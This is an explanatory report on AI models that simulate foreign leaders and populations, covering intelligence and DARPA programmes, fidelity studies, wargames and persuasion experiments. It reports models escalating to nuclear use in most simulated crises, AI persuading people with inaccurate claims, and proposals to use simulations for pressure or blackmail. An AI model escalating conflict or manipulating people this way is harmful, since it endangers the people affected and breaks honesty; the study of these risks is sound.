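# Controlling access to AI models that can simulate adversaries

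## What adversary simulation is and who builds it

Adversary simulation means using a model to imitate the beliefs, reasoning and likely actions of an opponent, whether a person, a group or a state. The practice is older than computers. Officers have long played the enemy in war games, and intelligence analysts have written profiles of foreign leaders. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, have made one form of it easy. Given a leader's profile, they will answer questions in that leader's voice within seconds.

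The Central Intelligence Agency spent two years developing a chatbot through which analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Teams of analysts have long used public information and spies' reports to write profiles meant to predict how a leader will behave. The chatbot helps with this work by letting analysts question a simulated leader and ask follow-ups. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put the tool into use.

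He did not discuss how good the answers are, and the officials in the report did not name the model, describe its training data or give an accuracy figure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the chatbot improves on the written profiles. To judge that, they would need to know its fidelity, meaning how closely its answers and choices match those of the people it simulates.

Officials were more open about where the technology comes from. Dawn Meyerriecks, who reviewed the agency's technology for its then director, William Burns, told the newspaper that the CIA had long believed it could do everything itself and had to learn to adapt commercial products. Mulchandani's job was to make it easier for companies to sell to the agency. Selling to it was hard because the CIA's needs are secret, so a firm cannot know what to offer, and because the approvals for one contract filled a six-foot-long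 chart. The agency has since declassified some descriptions of its problems so that firms can compete to solve them.

Andrei Klintsevich, who heads a Russian centre for the study of military and political conflicts, gives a much darker account of the same tool. According to Al Jazeera's Arabic report on a "digital copy" of Putin, he claims that CIA staff use simulated versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to practise pressure and blackmail. He offers no evidence that outsiders could check, and he has a reason to exaggerate because he concludes that Russia must build such systems too. But the use he describes is technically possible, since a simulation that shows which assurance would calm a leader can also show which threat would frighten him. A capability that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes is usually called dual use.

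The CIA's interest in AI has grown since then. Deputy director Michael Ellis announced in April 2026 that the agency had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report, and he promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help with basic tasks but not do their thinking for them (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He expects them in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). Director John Ratcliffe has since argued that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the agency cannot wait for one that is (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

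### The parts of a simulation

A working simulation needs a general model, data about the target, a way to make the model answer as the target would, and software that runs scenarios and records the results.

The general model supplies language, background knowledge and common patterns of argument. Its developer trained it on an enormous body of text, which usually includes speeches and interviews by well-known heads of state, along with press coverage of them. An ordinary commercial chatbot can therefore produce a passable imitation of a famous president with no further preparation. People who build adversary simulations buy a general model or download one for free, rather than making one specially.

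Data about the target supply what the general model lacks. When the model has little information about the target, it fills the gap with generic answers, which tend to be Western. In an interview for Military.com's *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior*, Svitlana Volkova, chief of AI at the research company Aptima, gave this as one reason for fitting simulated communities to real ones. At an intelligence agency, these data are the most secret part of the simulation. A transcript of a private conversation may improve the imitation, but it would expose the source if it leaked.

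The simplest way to use the data is a persona prompt, a text placed before the conversation that describes whom the model should play and what that person knows and wants. The prompt leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who can type into a chatbot can write one. If the material is too long for a prompt, software can search an archive at each question and insert the most relevant passages. A builder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, say ten thousand statements by the target, until it adopts the target's habits of speech and argument by default.

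The scenario software runs simulated actors through a situation many times, so that an analyst can test what changes their behaviour. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a president would react to a naval blockade. The software describes the blockade to the simulated president, passes the reply to a second simulated actor, such as the admiral commanding the blockade, and returns the admiral's move to the president. After ten such rounds, it stores the transcript and starts again. The analyst might order 500 runs in which an ally backs the president and 500 in which the ally stays out. If the simulated president escalates in 340 of the first set and 120 of the second, the ally's support evidently has a large effect in the simulation. The 68% rate in the first set is how often one model, with one prompt, produces that answer, not the real-world chance of escalation, and it could be used as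 a forecast only after comparison with real behaviour.

Volkova considers language models alone insufficient for modelling human behaviour. Her earlier work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used older kinds of neural network for processing sequences, which she also found inadequate. She now describes a compound system in which language models drive a number of agents, programs that can act on their own. Each agent keeps a memory of what has happened to it, and reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, adjusts how it acts. Because the agents remember and respond to one another, the simulation can develop over time in ways that no single prompt would produce.

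The data about the target are usually the only one of these parts that an intelligence service has and others lack. The model is commercial or public, and a competent programmer can write simple scenario software. Anything a builder makes from the data, such as a detailed prompt, a searchable archive or a fine-tuned model, retains some of the data's sensitivity.

### Weights, hosted access and adapters

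Most disputes over controlling such systems are about who holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The computer converts a user's question into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights, and converts the result back into words. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

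Many developers keep the weights and sell hosted access, so customers send questions to the developer's servers and receive only the answers. The developer can record the questions, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can also offer tiered access, giving users different capabilities according to who they are and what it has verified about them. The developer has none of these controls over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. A user can run the model on a private machine without the developer having any record of it, and can train the model not to refuse.

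Privacy is one reason for a defence laboratory to prefer open weights. A researcher who sends a provider a profile of a foreign general and asks what would make him back down tells that provider a good deal about an operation. The laboratory can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, or by persuading a company to install a closed model on the laboratory's own isolated network. A company that does so can see much less of how the laboratory uses the model.

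Fine-tuning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the trainer freezes the original model and trains a small correction to some of its grids of numbers. For example, a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. The trainer writes the correction as the product of two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. The resulting file, called an adapter, is a small set of extra weights that changes how the large model behaves. One general model could have many adapters, one for each foreign leader. An adapter is much easier to copy than its model, but it does nothing without that model.

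Someone without a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A user of a hosted simulation could ask it thousands of questions, save the answers and fine-tune an open-weight model on them. The copy would also reproduce the original's mistakes.

### A person, an organisation, a population

Simulating a named person requires more than public speeches, which show what a leader wants others to hear. Private conversations, biography and past decisions show more of what the leader believes. But the most important decisions are rare. A president may face two or three real military crises in a career, too few to learn a pattern from, so the builder has to rely on other evidence. Klintsevich takes the CIA tool very seriously, but even he doubts that it can capture Putin, because he thinks Putin's private life is too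 well guarded for accurate analysis. He expects the Americans to model the people around Putin instead.

Modelling a decision-maker is easier when that person cooperates. CoVar (2026), a small American defence company, announced a DARPA contract for a system that represents individual decision-makers by a set of measured attributes. It is meant to match AI tools to the people on one's own side who must rely on them, so that they can trust the tools and delegate to them. A friendly commander can answer a questionnaire and explain a choice afterwards. An adversary will do neither, so the measurements would not carry over to hostile subjects, though some of the modelling technique probably would.

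Simulating an organisation, rather than just its leader, requires data on who reports to whom, who distrusts whom, how it recruits and how orders travel. A builder can give the whole group one persona, which is quick but hides disagreement, or simulate several members who argue until they reach a decision. For an armed group, the stated creed is also evidence. James and Brahimi (2025), in *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare*, propose training models on religious texts, manifestos and the testimonies of martyrs to simulate the Islamic State and Boko Haram. They expect this to reveal what a count of fighters and attacks would miss, such as when a symbolic event might set off a suicide bombing, or whether killing a leader would splinter a group into more extreme offshoots. The suggestion is reasonable, but propaganda records how a movement wants to appear, so a model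 trained on it may portray members as more devout and consistent than they are.

To simulate a population, a builder needs broad data, and no individual matters much. Volkova described networks of agents that researchers fit to real communities using surveys, news, and data from Telegram, X and VK (a Russian social network). The output is a distribution that shows, for example, what share of a simulated town believes a rumour and how fast the rumour spreads. Keeping the data secret protects very little, because much of it is public or for sale. Volkova called validation, which means checking the simulation against real behaviour, "totally understudied", especially for populations.

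### Kallisti and the modelling of beliefs

DARPA opened its own programme in this field in February 2025. Its solicitation, *Kallisti* (2025), invites proposals for an "algorithmic theory of mind". In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs to others, including beliefs one knows to be false. DARPA wants to model what an adversary believes about the situation, what it counts as risk and reward, and the strategies it uses to get the outcomes it wants. Algorithms and human experts would then work together in simulation to explore far more courses of action than people can manage now. The stated purpose is "deterrence and compellence", which means keeping an opponent from acting and pressing it to act.

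A hypothetical example, not taken from DARPA, shows why DARPA would model beliefs and rewards separately instead of extrapolating from past behaviour. In the example, a government mobilises its army whenever *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to an attack, *L* is the loss that mobilising would avert and *c* is the cost of mobilising, here 10. One government puts the chance of attack at 60% and the avertable loss at 20, which gives 12. Another puts the chance at 5% and the loss at 500, which gives 25. Both mobilise. If a credible assurance then halves both probabilities, the first government's figure falls to 6 and it stands down, while the second's falls to 12.5 and it stays mobilised. A model that had only learned to copy past mobilisations would have predicted the same response from both, because their past behaviour was the same.

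The example also shows that the task is hard, because many combinations of belief and value fit the same behaviour. The modeller needs other evidence about what the opponent thinks, and that evidence is often thin or deliberately misleading.

Kallisti is to last 30 months, in three sprints of 12, 6 and 12 months. DARPA expected to choose several teams, and each must meet the goals of one sprint before entering the next. Proposals were due on 4 April 2025, so a team that started that autumn would finish in 2028. The public notice does not commit the programme to language models or any other technique. Further details are in an addendum that DARPA treats as controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government does not publish. Keller (2025) reported in *Wanted*, a trade-press article on the solicitation, that companies had about a week to request the addendum.

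The programme was originally called Theory of Mind. The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord*, an opinion piece hostile to the project, quotes the earlier announcement, in which DARPA spoke of "deterring or incentivizing" adversaries. It treats the new name, which alludes to the apple that began the Trojan War, as a bad omen. The change of wording matters little, because Keller's article uses both versions for the renamed programme, and an effort to change what an opponent does will involve influence under either.

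### "Taught" and "nurtured" consciousness

Belief emulation is the part of a simulation that reproduces what the opponent believes and values, rather than copying past actions. The term appears in *Conscious Advantage*, a preprint dated 1 September 2025 by John James, the principal author, and Tennant. James writes that a simulation must contain both "taught consciousness", which covers facts, doctrine and formal procedure, and "nurtured consciousness", which covers what a person absorbs from culture, history, trauma and identity. He then proposes a "nurtured kill chain". A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which a military finds, tracks and strikes a target, and James would add to each step an estimate of how the adversary perceives events. The preprint applies the idea to Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and armed groups such as the Islamic State.

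James and Brahimi give a more concrete example in the Atlantic Council article. A Chinese commander whose outlook was partly shaped by the 1979 war with Vietnam may be cautious in mountainous terrain. Field manuals would not reveal this, but a model trained on Chinese military memoirs and histories might pick it up. James and Brahimi hope such models will help with what they call strategic empathy, a disciplined effort to see interests and threats as the adversary sees them, which they expect to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They also write that China is reportedly investing in culturally informed military AI.

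James and Brahimi offer little evidence that language models can do this. They point to false-belief tests, in which one character hides an object, another moves it, and the test-taker must say where the first will look. Language models have passed such tests, but the story in each test states everything the character saw, and the right answer follows from it. A model simulating a foreign general has no such account to work from. James and Brahimi propose sensible measures of success, including better escalation forecasts and a check against observed behaviour, but report no results on either. They describe their preprint as conceptual. James also has a financial interest in the subject as the founding partner of BOKA Capital, which invests in military AI companies.

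James and Brahimi say that the two terms are their own and not standard in AI. Neither term implies that a machine is aware of anything, even though the preprint draws on scientific theories of consciousness. In engineering terms, the distinction is mostly about where the material comes from. A field manual and a grandmother's war stories would reach the model in the same way, as text in a prompt or a training set. In *The Logos and Limits of Artificial Cognition*, a paper on military AI, Annett and Giordano (2025) write that the danger is that AI "may be mistaken for us". An analyst would make that mistake by taking a fluent simulated general for the real one.

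### A proposal for cognitive digital twins

The most ambitious public proposal comes from a later paper by the same two writers. *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI* (Giordano and Annett, 2026), published on 30 July by a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues for "neurocognitive intelligence", the collection and analysis of whatever shapes an adversary's decisions, from emotional drivers to organisational habits. The main tool would be the "cognitive digital twin", a simulation of one person, group or population that operators update as new data about the subject arrive.

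In this design, several AI agents work in parallel. One studies political discourse, another the psychology of the leadership, and a third social media sentiment, while others compare the results with historical precedents and new intelligence. A supervising program merges their findings into a single assessment. The digital twin then gives probabilities for how its subject would respond under various conditions. Analysts use these to try to find the point at which a conflict would escalate, or an opening for influence. Constant updating distinguishes the twin from a chatbot with a fixed profile, but it also makes the analogy with engineering weaker. A digital twin of a jet engine receives readings from sensors inside the engine. A foreign cabinet provides no such data, and if it suspects that a twin exists, it can plant statements to mislead the analysts' model.

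Giordano and Annett want to act before an opponent does. Their aims include fracturing an organisation's cohesion and redirecting its research. They apply the idea particularly to biological weapons, where a twin might help explain why a group wants such a weapon. They would keep people in charge of consequential decisions, attach an uncertainty estimate to every output and set rival models against one another. Their recommendations include a joint centre across government agencies and validated twins of leadership teams and hostile networks. The essay presents a design without a working system or test, and Giordano and Annett state that the views are their own and not necessarily the government's.

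### Three meanings of "classification"

Debates over how to handle these systems use the word "classification" for three separate acts that are easy to confuse.

In AI safety, classifying a model means sorting it by risk. A developer or government tests what the model can do and compares the result with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards are required. In security classification, a government marks information as secret and limits access to cleared people who need it. In trade law, an official or exporter classifies a product by finding the entry that covers it on a control list. In the United States, many of these entries have an Export Control Classification Number, which helps determine whether an export control applies. An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons.

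Suppose a contractor fine-tunes an open-weight model on a foreign general's intercepted calls and saves the result as an adapter. The government would very probably classify the adapter as secret, because someone might extract traces of the calls from it, but anyone could still download the original model. Risk testers might find the two combined unimpressive and place them below every threshold. Neither decision would settle whether the contractor may send the adapter to a laboratory in an allied country. Conversely, a commercial model that imitates people extremely well could merit a high risk rating even if it learned only from public text and contained no government secrets. Kallisti's addendum shows that access can be restricted without classification, since it was controlled unclassified information and DARPA still made companies apply to read it.

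## How accurately models simulate people and adversaries

Researchers measure how accurate a simulation of a person is by asking the person and the simulation the same questions, then comparing the answers. This requires the person's cooperation, so nearly all the good evidence is about ordinary volunteers. There is little evidence about adversaries beyond a handful of wargames.

### The 85% figure

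*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for many later tests. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly resembled the adult population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewed each participant for two hours about their life and views, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

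The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They completed a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they did everything except the interview again. The repeat matters because people contradict themselves, and it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match someone better than that person does. Park and colleagues therefore divided the simulation's agreement with a person by the person's agreement with their own later answers. They called the result normalised accuracy. For the General Social Survey it came to:

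normalised accuracy = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

The 85% can mislead because it is accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. The simulations gave the right answer about 69% of the time, or on 122 of the 177 questions. Random guessing would have got 27% right, which is 0.33 on the normalised scale. A model that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14. Normalising also makes inconsistent people look easy to simulate. If someone repeats only 60% of their answers, a simulation that matches 51% of them also scores 0.85.

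The simulations did worse on the economic games, which are the closest thing in the study to decisions with consequences. The normalised correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean that a simulation matches people's choices as well as they match their own when they repeat the games. Simulations based on interviews had errors no smaller than those based on demographic facts alone. In the psychology experiments, the simulations reproduced the same four of five effects that the participants showed, but made them much too large. One effect was 0.33 standard deviations among the participants and 2.97 in the simulations.

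In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper and reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model than the GPT-4o they had used before. They also dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had largely covered. Accuracy with interviews alone was 69.4%. Dropping the easy questions may hide some improvement, but two years of rapid progress in AI made surprisingly little difference. Adding each participant's other survey answers to the prompt raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

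In the games, no prompted simulation did better than predicting the sample average for everybody, because the simulated players stayed too close to whatever choice earned the most money. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations, so they have an interest in good results, but they report these poor results plainly.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, treats Park's work as the strongest evidence so far that a simulation can match a particular individual. It also points out that this evidence is narrow, because the study compared only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. The researchers did not have participants' friends talk to the simulations, nor did they follow participants for years to see whether the simulations stayed accurate as those people changed.

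### Harder tests

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested simulations of people on questions far removed from the data used to build them. They used a public dataset of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences and habits of thought, and created a "twin" of each person by putting all of that person's answers into the prompt. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that picks 6 when the person picked 5 scores 0.83.

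| What the answers came from | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with over 500 personal answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using the 500 answers rather than only 14 demographic facts improved the twins' accuracy by 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people, but it was still low at 0.197. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

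Park's team had reported much higher correlations. Peng's team explains that Park's team calculated correlations across many questions for each person, while Peng's team calculated them across people for each question. It is easier to score well on Park's measure. Almost everyone rates murder as worse than littering, for example, so a twin that knows only what people in general think will predict the pattern of any one person's answers fairly well. An analyst who simulates a particular general wants to know how he differs from other generals, and only Peng's measure is relevant to that. Peng's team also complains that outsiders cannot properly check the 85% figure because Park's team has kept the interviews private.

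In Park's revision, when the model had only demographic facts, its answers agreed more with a generic simulation than with the real person, as Peng's team had also found. With interview and survey data combined, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic version 64%. These results are compatible with Peng's because Park's best simulations had the person's replies to neighbouring survey questions in the prompt, while Peng's twins had to deal with entirely new studies. Like Peng's twins, a simulated leader in a new crisis would have to respond to an entirely new situation.

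Models can also simulate populations inaccurately, even though errors about individuals could cancel out. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes how Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to build twins of its own survey panel and asked them nearly 300 questions from early 2026. The results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. The twins also agreed with one another far too much. In an example from Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins thought that China gained more than America from trade between the two, compared with 42% of real Americans.

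In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but the simulated twins gave 46% both times, close to the real figure of a year earlier. Most of the error came from Republicans, whose real approval had dropped to 69% by April while their twins stayed at 88%. The model reproduced old opinions and missed the people who had changed their minds. This is the result that should worry intelligence analysts most, because a simulation of a foreign leader would be most valuable when he changes his mind.

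Models are better at predicting which of several influences will work. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for studies that came out after the model's training data ended, so memorization does not explain it. Prominent open-weight models also showed a high correlation. But the predictions consistently overstated the size of the effects, so a user could learn which message is likely to work better but would get a poor idea of how much better.

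### Security behaviour and the effect of the prompt

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a topic somewhat closer to defenders' concerns in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They took 30 tests from published research on people's attitudes and behavior around online security and privacy, and checked whether simulated populations reproduced the findings. Each of the twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

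Those scores are worse than they look because, on the tests of behaviour, a simulation in which the experimental change makes no difference scores 50 by construction. The average on these tests was 56 when the model had only demographic facts. Stronger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 scored 50 overall, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61. Li and colleagues suspect that capable models reason too consistently to imitate people who take shortcuts, which fits the money-maximising players in Park's games. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, are now out of date, but Park's results with Opus 5.5 give little reason to think their successors have solved the problem.

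The wording of the persona could matter more than the model. In one of the original experiments, people revealed more about themselves on a casual-looking website than on a professional one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 on this test when the persona was a bare list of demographic facts. With the same weights but a longer persona tailored to the scenario, it scored 1, because the longer persona made the simulated person distrust the casual site and trust the professional one.

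### Centaur and the question of reasons

Developers can also train a model directly on human choices. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on Psych-101, a dataset of more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the existing models that psychologists had written for such experiments. They presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

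Critics object mainly to that last claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that Centaur provides no mechanism for how people make choices, and that the same method could fit data unrelated to minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that examining only a system's outputs cannot show whether it reasons as people do or gets the same answers in another way.

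Even if the goal is only to predict choices, the reasons behind them matter when circumstances change. For example, two governments that mobilise for different reasons can respond differently to the same assurance. Belief emulation is supposed to supply those reasons, but a score for matching choices does not measure whether it does.

### Simulated adversaries in wargames

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 trial in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard with a naval escort. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. The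 model had to make a single national decision each turn.

The simulated Russia was a convincing adversary. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage. The attachés recognised Russian habits in this response. It also divided them between those who wanted to press on and those who urged restraint, an effect that a human team playing Russia would have wanted.

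The institute also asked four outside specialists on Russia to review the simulation. Reviewers found the simulated state too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or acted out of anger, and it ran without the delays, corruption and bad information that hamper the real one. It also got facts wrong, offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell there. Wolfe attributes much of this caution to the prompt, which rewarded restraint and described Putin's government as an institution without profiling Putin himself.

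The exercise therefore measured the designers' assumptions as well as the model. The reviewers could only judge whether the moves looked Russian, because nobody knows what Moscow would have done. Specialists also need the least help with leaders who behave as they expect. Wolfe concedes that validating such behaviour is "inherently difficult".

Comparing models with human players is a firmer test. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave the same crisis to language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed considerably in particular actions, and the simulated discussions within a team were implausibly harmonious. Whether the researchers told the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.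 This is a serious defect in a tool for imitating particular people, although the models are now old and newer ones may follow a persona better. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the models play like these experts, not like China's leaders.

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, with no human players. Each model had to reflect on the situation and forecast its opponent's move before acting. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Payne says the results offer insight into "machine psychology".

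Panda and Reddie accept that description but reject any broader one. They see a wargame as a method for studying human judgement, so a game without humans produces data about models. There has also been no nuclear war between states to check the results against. Panda and Reddie suggest that the models escalate because the classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to de-escalate, so the models were trained on far more of the reasoning that leads to escalation.

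A reply in War on the Rocks, which had published their essay, proposes a different cause. In its simulation of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, the governments kept finding ways out of the crisis, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the designers ordered that government to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in allowing free-form moves rather than choices from a menu, and they do not claim to know which change mattered.

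Still, the George Mason game supports the same conclusion. The simulated Russia was cautious when the prompt penalised escalation, and an order to win led to nuclear war. An adversary's apparent character in such games may therefore reflect the designer's instructions rather than the real adversary. Repeating the game does not solve this problem because, as the reply in War on the Rocks points out, a thousand runs of one model measure that model very precisely but carry the same bias every time.

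### Why volunteers are poor evidence about a hostile leader

Park and colleagues had 1,052 people and 177 questions, so they could compare simulated and real answers about 186,000 times. An agency simulating a president may have only three crises to test against. Suppose it builds ten rival simulations of him, each no better than a coin toss at predicting whether he will escalate. Each has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three crises right. The chance that at least one of the ten does so, despite having no predictive power, is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%.

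The general model was trained on accounts of how older crises ended, so using them as extra test cases could reward recall rather than prediction. Peng and colleagues raise the same worry about tests that rely on famous psychology experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues were able to address it by separately analyzing studies that appeared after the model's training, but a single leader may have faced only one crisis, or none, since a model was trained.

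Each crisis also shows only the choice the leader made. If he backed down when an ally stayed out, nobody can rerun the crisis with the ally's support to see whether he would have fought. Psychologists can randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a situation, but researchers can't do that with a president. So when a simulated president escalates far more often with an ally's support than without it, the simulation may have the direction of the effect right but greatly overstate its size. Even simulations using Park's richest data on cooperative people overstated experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9.

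Deception also makes adversaries harder to simulate accurately. Park's volunteers received $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and had little reason to lie. A leader speaks for effect, so a simulation based on his speeches may predict the next one very well, and score highly, while being wrong about what he believes. Researchers couldn't calculate normalised accuracy for him, because they would have to ask him the same questions twice and trust his answers.

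Simulations of leaders may still be accurate. A head of state leaves a much longer public record than any volunteer, and the institutions around him limit what he can do. Analysts could test a simulation on small, frequent decisions, such as votes at the United Nations or the timing of military exercises, if they recorded its predictions beforehand. Dozens of correct forecasts would be some evidence that the simulation is accurate. They would be weaker evidence of its accuracy in a war, because a leader who is predictable about routine business may not be predictable when his survival is at stake.

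### What a "high fidelity" rule would have to specify

Any rule that restricts "high-fidelity" simulators needs a measure of fidelity, and the choice of measure could decide which simulators are restricted. The researchers who built the dataset that Peng's team used had earlier reported that its twins reached 88% of people's own consistency. On Peng's new questions, twins of the same people had an average correlation of 0.20 with them. A threshold of 80% of human consistency would have restricted these twins in the earlier test, but a correlation threshold of 0.5 would not have restricted them in the later one.

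The rule would also have to specify whether it rates a model alone or together with its prompt and data. One model scored 76 with one persona and 1 with another on the same test, and Park's best simulations did better because they used interviews and survey answers that the researchers had collected themselves. A developer who tests a general model before release has neither the user's data nor the user's prompt, so the test would miss much of what determines how accurately the model simulates a given person.

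To test how accurately a system simulates adversaries, regulators would have to use volunteers as stand-ins. A system could score well on volunteers and still fail to imitate a hostile general. A system with a low score could also be harmful, because a simulation can misjudge the size of every effect yet correctly pick the more persuasive of two messages, which may be all a manipulator needs.

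## What an attacker could gain from an accurate simulation

Most attackers can already use a capable general model, and some can hire people who know the target well. A simulation helps them only if it adds to what these already provide. Researchers have measured how much it might add for persuasion, but there is much less evidence on imitating trusted people, recruiting extremists and predicting an opponent's moves.

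### What a model can do without simulating anyone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

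The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to research the issues and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it 5.9 points further than they did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

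The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of its arguments. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. No experiment varied the information the AI had about its listener, so the results show what an attacker can achieve with an ordinary model and no simulation.

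These are laboratory results with paid volunteers, and few people outside a study would give a stranger 14 minutes to change their mind about policy. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

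### Whether knowing the target helps

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments on AI persuasion have used generic messages, so fewer studies have tested tailored ones. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received personal information about the participant they faced. Debating GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view by 81.7%, compared with debating a person who lacked it. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, the increase was 21.3%, which could easily be due to chance.

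The apparent gain from personal data is large but uncertain, because the plausible ranges overlap widely (26% to 161% with the information and −17% to 77% without it). Human debaters who received the same information did no better than those who didn't.

A far larger study found a much smaller gain from personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways, including putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt and fine-tuning models on data that also included facts such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of less than half a point on the 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

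| Change to the persuader | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Scoring possible replies and sending the best (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Scoring possible replies and sending the best (leading commercial models) | 0.63 |

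Tailoring a message to the wrong kind of person can be worse than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

These findings do not rule out a large gain from a detailed simulation of one person. A few facts in a prompt are a poor substitute for a cognitive digital twin built from years of private letters. The experiments also dealt with public issues, on which the same information will persuade many people. A blackmailer needs a threat that will work on a particular official, and an average over 77,000 volunteers is almost no help in finding it.

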